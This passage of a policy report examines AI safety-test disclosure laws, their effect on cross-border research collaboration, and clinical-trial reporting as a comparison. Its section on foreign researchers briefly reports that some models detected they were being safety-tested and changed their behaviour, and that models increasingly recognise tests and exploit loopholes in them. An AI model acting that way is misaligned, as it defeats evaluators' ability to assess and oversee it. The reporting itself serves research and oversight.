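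In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. They asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information on six companies themselves. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

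The fall from 58 to 41 partly reflects new criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, and the index also covered a different set of companies. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025.

Companies generally disclosed that they had tested their models for risks. They were much worse at explaining their methods, and Wan and colleagues concluded that this limits the tests' value to outsiders. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the questions may score high on a test of dangerous knowledge without being able to do much with that knowledge. It may also have learned to refuse the exact requests in a safety test while still accepting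 similar ones.

Chinese companies look less far behind on this index. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta average 30, which implies an average of about 40 for the other four companies in the group. Most of the 100 indicators are unrelated to safety tests, so a company can get a respectable score while publishing very little that a foreign safety researcher could use.

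The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a narrower comparison. It lists the dangerous-capability tests that each company describes and marks what the company does not mention. The entry for Anthropic includes 23 private hacking challenges, developed with the security company Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers in Warsaw can see from this entry that the tests were extensive, but they cannot repeat the hacking challenges because those are private.

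### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that most companies reported either what a model could do without safeguards or how well its safeguards work, but not both. Either result can mislead without the other, even if it is accurate.

Researchers tested four models, since replaced by newer ones, to show why it matters both what a model knows and whether it will help with harmful requests. They first asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, worded harmlessly enough not to set off the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

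| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Judging how dangerous a model is requires both its knowledge score and its compliance rate. o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o complied with far more of the dangerous requests. o1 and Gemini had similar compliance rates, which makes them about equally safe as long as the safeguards hold. If an attacker got round the safeguards or stole the model's weights, o1 would be a more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini.

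Bowen and colleagues also could not get access to the versions without safeguards, so they used harmless wording as a substitute. They call the study a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

Among the developers reviewed, OpenAI published results for both the finished o1 model and a version that rarely refused requests. Anthropic published results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only for versions that rarely refused requests, while Google published results only for the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. A law that requires a summary of "results" could leave this gap open, since a company that ran only one kind of test could summarise only that kind.

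### Voluntary and compulsory publication

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that did not. The gap is weak evidence that European rules improve safety reporting. Wan and colleagues attribute most of it to information such as usage policies, which has little to do with test results. Companies that already publish a lot may also be more willing to sign. With only 13 companies in the index, a single score like IBM's 95 can change a group's average substantially.

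Customers seem to make a larger difference. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Business customers can refuse to buy a model they know too little about. A foreign university that wants to study the model can't apply that pressure, so it has more to gain from a legal duty to disclose.

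The index came out in December 2025, a month before California's law took effect, so it can serve as a baseline. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests judging the law's first year by how valuable the information from the reports is. This is a better test than counting documents, because a company can comply by filing a report that hardly anyone finds useful.

Ziosi and co-authors published an assessment in November 2026 as a guide to putting the law into practice. It does not settle how useful the reports have been. They see the law as an essential first step, but conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of them now work for organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the state emergency office that receives the confidential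 reports.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. In February 2026, within days of the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group alleged that the company had violated the law with that model. The allegation does not establish a violation, but it shows that outsiders can at least use the law to challenge a particular release quickly.

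Publication also doesn't stop a company from lowering its standards. In July 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, a third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Reviewers can notice such changes more easily when commitments are published, because they can compare the old version with the new one.

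### How researchers abroad have used the results

In the most direct reuse of a test, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, ran a version of one of Anthropic's tests on Chinese models. The test puts a model in a fictional situation in which someone threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that several of the models could detect that they were in a test and changed their behaviour.

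This work connected three countries, but a laboratory can run another company's published test without partnering with that company, so publishing a method can replace a collaboration as well as start one. The laboratory needed the test scenarios themselves and could have done little with a page of Anthropic's scores. A summary of the kind SB 53 requires would probably not have been enough.

Researchers can also compare conclusions without sharing materials. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached findings similar to those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. If groups working separately under different political systems find the same problems, those problems are less likely to come from one group's methods.

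The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the largest international review of AI risks, relies on companies for some of its evidence. Over 100 experts guided its writing, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Few people outside the companies could have tested those models before release, so officials in Kenya or Chile, which both nominated experts, would have had little chance of learning this themselves.

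Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A company could therefore publish a wrong result in good faith. Foreign researchers would be unlikely to notice the error without the test's methods and perhaps transcripts of the model's answers.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) also used published safety evaluations by companies and academics in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a risk assessment led from Beijing and Cambridge. Contributors to the assessment included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. Qiao and colleagues asked governments to coordinate testing so that it produces "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". They would probably not have made this a priority if existing reports had given them all they needed.

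A similar group met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, ByteDance and Alibaba. The contributors hoped that their work would "highlight where more transparency and reporting are needed to enable research". California's law had been in force for four months by then, and it had evidently not kept employees of American developers away. People who attend a conference on AI safety are more likely than most to favour reporting, but theirs are the joint projects that the laws would supposedly deter.

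When a company publishes no test results, researchers abroad have to do all the testing themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai reported no results on cybersecurity benchmarks for its model GLM-5.2, so CAISI, the American institute, had to rely on its own tests. It found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. CAISI would probably have tested a Chinese model anyway, but it could have checked published results for discrepancies with its own. After DeepSeek released R1 without a safety evaluation, several security companies and research institutions tested it separately and found serious weaknesses. The finding was more convincing because they agreed, though some of them could perhaps have studied something else if DeepSeek had published a thorough test.

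### Whether published results help attackers

Criminals planning an attack can use published test results to pick a model with weak safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a public ranking of AI models' security, and its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a hundredfold difference between the safeguards of frontier models.

Anyone can try to get round the safeguards of a model already on sale, and determined attackers will do so whether or not a ranking exists. A school or a small company is much less likely to test those safeguards before buying, so the ranking probably helps customers more than attackers. It also gives developers near the bottom a reason to improve.

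Attackers also get more from working software than from test scores. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The attacker would still have had those agents if safety reports had been withheld.

A company can also warn people about a model's dangerous capabilities before it releases the weights for download. Z.ai revealed that its next model, GLM-5.3, had become so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed safety testing first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the resulting delay.

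Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and should consider publishing the raw scores. Neither disclosure would reveal how to make a weapon. Government institutes would get a version of the model without safeguards, under strict security.

The objection is stronger against publishing the test materials themselves, though the danger depends on the test. The fictional scenarios that Neo Research reused pose little danger. For a test of whether a model can help make a virus more contagious, it may be better to share the materials only with laboratories that can protect them, even though most researchers abroad would then be unable to use them.

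### Whether companies publish only good news

Z.ai's record fits the suspicion that companies choose which test results to publish. It reported no cybersecurity benchmarks for GLM-5.2, which CAISI found less capable than the American models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For GLM-5.3, it published a benchmark on which only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better among the models tested. It also announced that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. Two releases are too few to prove a pattern, and Z.ai may have started taking these tests more seriously. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

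A high hacking score can worry a government, but it can also attract a security company that wants to find flaws in its own software. A developer may therefore be more willing to publish evidence that its model is dangerous than evidence that its safeguards are weak.

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's figures on severely harmful actions by Mythos 5.1 are unflattering, even though the previous model did worse. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 admitted that they could not show their models were safe without those safeguards.

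Even when the law requires companies to report safety tests, they largely choose which tests to run. Outsiders can partly make up for this by running their own. If a developer exaggerates how reliably its public model refuses dangerous requests, a laboratory in another country can send the model such requests and count how many it refuses. But the laboratory cannot check a claim about what the model could do without its safeguards unless the developer gives it access to a version without them.

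## Co-authorship records and surveys of researchers

If reporting laws made AI researchers less willing to work with people abroad, fewer papers would eventually have authors in more than one country. The available counts can't show this yet, because most stop in 2024 or earlier and the laws in California and South Korea took effect in January 2026. Some measures of international co-authorship had already been falling for years. For American work with China, the best-documented cause of the decline is a different kind of disclosure rule, which required scientists to declare their foreign ties. Scientists who left something out could lose their grants or jobs.

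### How many AI papers are international

The newest detailed count, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. It sorts the papers into five subfields and gives the share in each with authors from more than one country. In 2020–2024 that share was 40% in computer vision and 38% in web search and information retrieval, and was still rising in both. In language processing it grew from 11% to 31% over the whole period. In the subfield labelled "AI" it peaked at 36% in 2015–2019. In machine learning it fell sharply after 2020, and Li and colleagues speculate that worsening relations between the United States and China contributed.

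Li and colleagues also counted pairs of authors instead of papers, with less favorable results. In most subfields, the share of pairs who worked in different countries peaked in 2010–2014 and then declined. They again suspect relations with China, but growth in team size alone could produce part of this decline. A paper by one American and one Canadian has one pair of authors, so 100% of its pairs are international. If three more Americans join, the paper has ten pairs, and only the four that include the Canadian are international. The share drops to 40% although no collaboration has ended. In the "AI" subfield, the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024.

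The sharp fall in machine learning may come partly from gaps in the data. Li and colleagues relied on OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used the same database and found no known country for 39% of AI papers from 2024, a jump that probably reflects changes in the database's coverage. A paper can't be counted as international if its authors' locations are unknown. Missing affiliations could also explain why the share of machine-learning papers with a company co-author fell to 11%, which is surprisingly low for a field in which Google publishes so much.

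Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, 6% more than the year before. A paper with American and Chinese authors adds one to each country's total, so the country totals don't measure how many papers were joint.

### The United States, China and Europe

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports this count from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Li and colleagues found that work between the two countries made up about 12.4% of international collaboration in the conference papers they examined from 2020–2024.

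Growth in joint American and Chinese AI papers had slowed well before any government required reporting of AI safety tests. Li and colleagues cite an earlier edition of the AI Index, which reported that the yearly number of these papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose only 2.1% in 2021. The United States first required reporting of red-team results in October 2023.

The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall even as the number of those papers rises. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) examines 20 subject areas and finds that China's share fell in all of them between 2018 and 2022, by between 2.7 percentage points (engineering) and 17.3 (psychology). The paper attributes much of this to the growth of research inside China. For example, if Chinese researchers published 1,000 papers, 200 of them with foreigners, and a few years later published 3,000,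 including 450 with foreigners, the international share would fall from 20% to 15% although the number of joint papers had more than doubled.

Growth on that scale is realistic for AI. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 5% in 2000 to 36% in 2025, while the American share fell from 28% to 12%. Stanford HAI puts the 2024 shares at only 18% for China and 7% for the United States, but its total includes papers with no known country. Without those papers, the shares would be roughly 29% and 12%.

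The nearest evidence for Europe is *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), which maps collaboration between countries using about two million AI papers. In 2017–2021 the United States had significant research links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and allies. The study's group of 28 European countries, the current EU members and Britain, were only loosely connected to one another. None of these studies gives a recent count of papers co-written by American and European authors. Such a count would be more useful here than another one for China, because the EU has the strictest reporting duties.

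Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers. A large majority of the papers had none. The counts leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they end before the first American reporting duty began. A paper with co-authors in both Britain and China counts once for each country, so adding up the country counts would overstate the total.

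None of these researchers tested whether safety-test reporting affected co-authorship, but they suggest several other things that might. One is AI itself. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of papers in the journal PLOS ONE, offers the hypothesis that scientists who once relied on a native English-speaking co-author for help with the writing now use a language model. Migration may also matter, since people who move abroad often keep writing with their old colleagues. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017.

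### Investigations of scientists with ties to China

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in practice the programme mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. Officials openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen, including Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After Chen's arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

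The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own investigations. In August 2018 its director asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their funding or jobs.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, estimated what the NIH investigations did to research. They took 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had published with people in other foreign countries but not in China. They then followed both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021. Because papers take time to appear, they treated 2019 as the first year the investigations could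 have affected. In simplified form, their equation is

Output = β × (ties to China × 2019 or later) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

The scientist effect removes lasting differences between people, such as talent or training. The year effect removes anything that affected all scientists equally in a given year. The controls allow trends to differ by a scientist's earlier output and by whether the scientist was Asian. β measures the extra change among scientists with ties to China after the investigations began.

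The estimates below come from a version of the analysis that reweights the scientists so that the two groups start with similar backgrounds and publication records. The standard error is how far chance alone would typically move each estimate.

| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in PubMed, a database of life-science research | −2.1% | 0.5 points |
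| Citations of those papers | −10.1% | 1.2 points |
| Papers outside PubMed | +1.4% | 0.8 points |
| Citations of those papers | −5.7% | 1.4 points |
| All papers | −1.1% | 0.6 points |
| Citations of all papers | −10.5% | 1.2 points |

Scientists with ties to China had averaged 5.9 PubMed papers a year, so a 2.1% fall means about one fewer paper every eight years. Citations fell much more. Jia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the papers had become weaker or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them.

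Most of those affected were not under investigation. Even if all 214 scientists had been in the sample and had stopped publishing, the group's output would have fallen by only about 0.6%, assuming they were as productive as the rest. The effect was also no different at universities with publicly reported cases. Researchers evidently changed their behaviour because of what had happened to others, and this is the best-measured example of such a chilling effect on cross-border research.

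The pandemic complicates the comparison, but the two groups began to diverge in 2019, before it started, and the losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China. Scientists didn't make up for lost Chinese partners by working more with researchers in other countries. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, told R&D World that losing a collaborator permanently hurts a researcher's productivity.

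Jia and colleagues measured scientists' output, which reflects decisions to collaborate only indirectly. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* summarises work by Geng, Wu and Chen (2025), who looked at co-authorship directly. They found a substantial fall in papers co-authored by American and Chinese researchers after the China Initiative, with effects that spread to other Western countries.

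Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with scientists in China or planned to. Some said they could legally combine federal funding with a Chinese partnership, but any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They also had to keep asking university administrators about changing rules. Several had become less willing to start new projects with scientists in China. A drop in new projects takes years to reduce the number of papers, so the long-run effect may be larger than the estimates.

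### What scientists said they feared

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 65% were worried about collaborating with China, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

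The 445 people who intended to avoid grants then gave their reasons. Of these, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes "in forms and disclosures" and 66% worried that their work with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion, so many had both concerns.

These percentages are probably too high. No list of all such scientists exists, so Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample, and people with bad experiences had more reason to reply. They carried out the survey on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case. They warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm, though two similar surveys had consistent results. The answers also describe intentions, and many people who think about leaving a country stay.

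They checked some of this against behaviour by using the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. The number returning was already rising steadily before 2018. Among less experienced scientists, it had reached four to five times its 2005–2010 level by then, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level outside the life sciences. The rise sped up after the China Initiative began, but most of the increase came earlier.

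Monica Bertagnolli, who became director of the NIH in 2023, acknowledged that official actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the Science journals, saw very little evidence that the China Initiative had uncovered any real transfer of trade secrets (*The China Initiative must end*, 2022).

### Declaring a partner and reporting a test

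Industry groups could fairly cite these studies as proof that disclosure rules can damage collaboration, but the rules studied required scientists to disclose the collaboration itself. A biologist could avoid both the reporting and the risk of making a mistake in it by ending work with colleagues in Shanghai. An AI developer that stops working with a foreign university still has to publish its test results, because the duty depends on the size of the model and the developer's revenue. Ending the partnership saves only the small amount of extra reporting that the joint work required.

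The penalties also fall on different people. Scientists risked their grants, careers and sometimes their freedom over forms they had filled in themselves. Under California's law, the developer pays any fine, and its lawyers can check the report first. A visiting researcher from Zurich who helped with the test doesn't have to file anything or be named in the report.

Jia and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing disclosure rules more than the effect of the rules themselves. Scientists were already supposed to disclose foreign support when the government began investigating old omissions in 2018, and the losses followed. A closer parallel in AI would be a state attorney general reviewing years of safety reports and prosecuting individual employees for what they had left out.

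The fear of making mistakes on forms could carry over to safety-test reporting, though. A small developer without a legal department might react to a vague reporting duty much as the 84% did, and avoid anything that seemed likely to complicate the report, possibly including a foreign partner's unfamiliar test. The risk would grow if a law made developers name their foreign partners, or if officials used safety reports to find people to investigate for other reasons. These are good reasons for lawmakers to keep questions about foreign ties out of safety reports.

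### Rules on data, exports and investment

AI projects in medicine face a more direct obstacle, because both governments restrict data that researchers would need to share. An American rule in force since 8 April 2025 prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China access to bulk human genomic data, according to Stanford Law School's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*. China also treats such data as a national security asset. *Balancing openness and control*, an Atlantic Council brief by Thibaut (2026), describes a system that permits selected international projects but makes it hard to pool data across borders.

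Suppose hospitals in Boston and Shanghai want to train a generative model on patients from both cities to suggest which mutations cause a disease. Each hospital may not be allowed to send its patients' genomes to the other. They might still compare methods or train separate models on their own patients, but a model trained on only one population may work badly for the other. A safety-reporting law has almost no effect on these obstacles. If the number of joint papers on medical AI fell after April 2025, the data rules would be the first explanation to check.

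Even so, the United States remained China's main foreign partner in research on human genetic material in the 2021–2024 permit data that *Statistic tells* analyses. The paper also describes American companies setting up subsidiaries in China to get round political obstacles. Co-authorship records can miss this kind of collaboration. If an American company's Shanghai subsidiary publishes with a Shanghai hospital, all the authors may have Chinese addresses, and their joint paper would then look purely domestic.

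Bucknall and colleagues list the checks that people face before they work with a rival country in other areas of AI. Academics may have to consult the US Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items, which includes encryption software. Companies have to report certain foreign investments to a government committee that reviews them for security risks. Bucknall and colleagues based their list on contact with experts, so it doesn't show how often any of these checks has stopped a project.

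A survey of AI researchers and companies could show whether reporting laws lead them to drop cross-border projects, but none of the studies here includes one. Xie and colleagues surveyed only scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, and did so before the first AI reporting duty existed. A useful survey would ask people which cross-border projects they had dropped in the past two years and why, before mentioning reporting. It would then ask how large each project's model was. Suppose 200 people described 50 dropped projects and blamed a reporting law for six of them. If four of those six used models far below the law's threshold, over-compliance would be a bigger problem than the law's requirements.

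### Comparing covered and uncovered developers

Researchers could also use Jia and colleagues' method to study the reporting laws themselves. They would choose some developers that California's law covers and some that it doesn't, and count each one's papers with foreign co-authors in 2024–2025 and again in 2027–2028. Leaving out 2026 would be best, because many papers from that year describe work that began before the law took effect. The estimated effect would be the average growth in these papers among covered developers minus the average growth among the others.

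Suppose joint papers grow by 20% on average among the uncovered developers, and the five covered ones have these results:

| Covered developer | Change in joint papers |
|---|---|
| A | −20% |
| B | 0% |
| C | +5% |
| D | +10% |
| E | +55% |

The covered developers average 10%, 10 points less than the others. The law seems to have held them back, but this result depends heavily on single companies. The gap grows to 21 points if E is excluded, which lowers the covered average to about −1%, and almost disappears if A is excluded, which raises it to 17.5%. E may have opened an office in London, or A may have stopped publishing research to protect its products. Either decision could completely change the result for reasons unrelated to the law.

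Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The five results have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 28 points. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 12 points. With only five companies, the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors, or 34 points, in each direction. The law's estimated effect is −10 points, but the data are consistent with anything from −44 to +24. The interval should be even wider, because this calculation assumes that researchers know the uncovered group's average exactly.

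Adding more uncovered developers would barely help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the five covered ones. Researchers would need about 120 covered developers with the same spread to narrow the interval to 5 points in each direction, and far fewer exist. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Jia and colleagues could detect a change of 2% because they had tens of thousands of scientists in each group.

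Counting papers instead of companies wouldn't solve the problem either. Five companies might publish 1,000 papers, which looks like a large sample, but if one company's managers decide to publish less, all its papers are affected at once.

Good comparison companies are also scarce. Suppose researchers rank three covered developers and three uncovered ones of similar size. The strongest evidence for deterrence this ranking could provide is that all three covered developers did worse than all three uncovered ones. There are 20 ways to divide six companies into two groups of three, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if the law had no effect.

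Researchers could learn more from the same few companies by comparing each one's work with foreign and domestic partners. Suppose a covered developer's safety papers with foreign universities fall 25%, from 20 to 15, while those with American universities fall 5%, from 40 to 38. A hiring freeze or a stricter publication policy would probably affect both kinds of paper, so it couldn't easily explain the 20-point gap. But visa rules could, and so could the White House's request in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers. The comparison would also miss any effect if the law reduced joint testing equally with foreign and domestic partners.

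A study could also follow outside researchers, as Jia and colleagues did. It would compare foreign academics who had published with covered developers to those who had published with uncovered ones. The sample might include thousands of people, but the same decisions at Google would affect everyone who had worked with Google, so the evidence would still depend on a handful of companies.

The New York and Illinois laws won't add much to such a study, because they apply to largely the same developers as California's. Researchers would learn far more if California lowered its threshold enough to cover several dozen smaller developers. They could then compare those companies with ones just below the new threshold, provided they had started counting joint projects before the change.

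## Compulsory reporting in medicine and biology

Economists found that after American law required drug companies to post the results of clinical trials, the companies dropped more projects and ran others more slowly, apparently because they were learning from their rivals or waiting to. American laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have also had to register and file reports since the early 2000s, and some cut back on work with foreigners. They mostly blamed background checks, security costs and the difficulty of shipping samples.

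### The duty to post trial results

A company tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in up to about 100 people, phase 2 looks for a benefit in several hundred patients, and phase 3 confirms the benefit in up to 3,000. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) traces how publication became compulsory. A 1997 US law first required companies to register some trials, and a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 leading medical journals began to reject trials not registered at the start, and new registrations rose from about 30 a week to 220.

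The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to register most drug trials from phase 2 onwards and post a summary of the results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors have 21 days from enrolling the first patient to register. The results are due within 12 months after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main question. A sponsor that misses these deadlines can be fined $10,000 a day and lose federal research grants.

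At first the law did not require results for drugs that regulators never approved, which left out most failures. A regulation called the Final Rule extended the requirement to those drugs in January 2017.

The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires sponsors to submit a summary of results within a year of a trial's end, with a version for lay readers. It also lets them apply once for permission to run a trial in several EU countries. If multinational trials became more common after 2022, the simpler application could be the reason, even if the reporting duty discouraged some of them.

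### How many sponsors complied

A reporting requirement can hardly deter sponsors if most of them ignore it. In the early years of the 2007 law, only 39.5% of the trials it covered had reported results within a year, and officials did not enforce its vague deadlines. Companies complied much more often for drugs that reached the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs and found that sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials subject to the law, compared with 10 of the 101 that predated it.

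The Final Rule brought a clear improvement in phase 2 trials, as Cunningham and colleagues found.

| Completed phase 2 trials | Results public within two years, 2010–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All company trials | 68% | 78% |
| Successful company trials | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful company trials | 60% | 75% |
| Trials by universities and other non-companies | About 20% | About 60% |

Many company results appeared right at the one-year deadline, when penalties begin, so the rule probably caused much of the increase. Companies had been slower to publish failures than successes, and the rule reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

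### Fewer and slower drug projects

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. Universities run many of the trials for some diseases, and the journals' policy had already pushed them to disclose details, so the 2007 law changed more for diseases where companies run nearly all the trials. The study compared company projects before and after the law, between diseases where companies run a larger or smaller share of the trials.

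Companies suspended about 11% of their projects in an average year. When the companies' share of trials was one standard deviation higher, the law raised suspensions by a further 4.9%, which would take the rate from 11% to about 11.5%. It also reduced new projects by 6.5%. The total number of trials still grew, but more slowly than before.

Hsu and colleagues think companies were learning from one another's failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project when its rivals dropped similar ones, perhaps because it saw a chance to win the market. After the law, it became more likely to drop its own project too. If the abandoned drugs would have failed anyway, the companies saved money and spared patients a useless trial. Their research spending also began to follow investment prospects more closely, though this doesn't show whether they spent less overall.

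One problem with this explanation is that the 2007 law did not require results for drugs that never won approval, so it should have revealed relatively few failures. Another is that suspensions had already risen in 2008, the year the registry began accepting results. Companies may have acted in anticipation or learned from fuller registrations, but something other than the law could also have affected the same diseases. Hsu and colleagues tested whether the financial crisis explained the result and concluded that it did not.

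The Final Rule offers a better test because it did cover unapproved drugs. Cunningham and colleagues found that the median company phase 2 trial took about 700 days before the rule and 900 afterwards. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Two years after starting, cancer trials were active at an average of fewer than four hospitals or clinics, down from about eight.

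Companies seem to have been waiting for other people's results. They slowed most when many trials of similar drugs had finished but their results had not yet been reported. Universities had the same reporting duty and complied much more than before, but their trials hardly slowed. If paperwork had caused the delays, it should have slowed the universities too.

Most of these figures compare trials before and after 2017, so other changes may have contributed. Some of the later trials also overlapped with the pandemic, although the analysis of unreported results stopped before 2020. In another, more favourable comparison of the same rule, the number of new trials rose 11.9% in medical conditions where sponsors had previously disclosed few results, relative to other conditions. Companies could have started more trials in those conditions and still run each one more slowly, but the two findings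 make it hard to say that compulsory publication reduces research.

### Partners and trials abroad

About half the projects that Hsu and colleagues studied had a partner, and partnerships were less common after the 2007 law. The drop could reflect deterrence, but it is a simple before-and-after difference, and the partners include American companies. Cunningham and colleagues counted trial sites but did not separate them by country. A direct test would compare the share of foreign sites in company trials before and after 2017, with university trials as the comparison group.

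Foreign universities have used the American registry even when American law did not require them to post results there. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 British university trials with overdue results in October 2020. The researchers' data classed only four of them as subject to the American legal duty to report. That number is too low, because a court had ruled in February that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, most of these universities' trials had little to do with American enforcement. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of them outside the law's requirements.

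### What readers did with the results

Anyone in any country can compare the registry with what researchers publish elsewhere. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the phase 3 trials it examined from leading journals.

Posting results may also have made it harder to hide or misrepresent a failed trial. Of the 29 neuropsychiatric trials from before the law that did not have a positive result, researchers left ten unpublished and published seven with a misleading interpretation. All six such trials from after the law were published, one with a misleading interpretation, though six is a small sample.

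*Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* (Bourveau, Capkun and Wang) found more reports of side effects and faulty products after the 2007 law, and more recalls by the companies it affected. But Hsu and colleagues found fewer reports of serious side effects from newer drugs. Both findings can be true if readers of the trial results were noticing problems with older products while companies abandoned risky new ones earlier.

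### Pathogen rules after 2001

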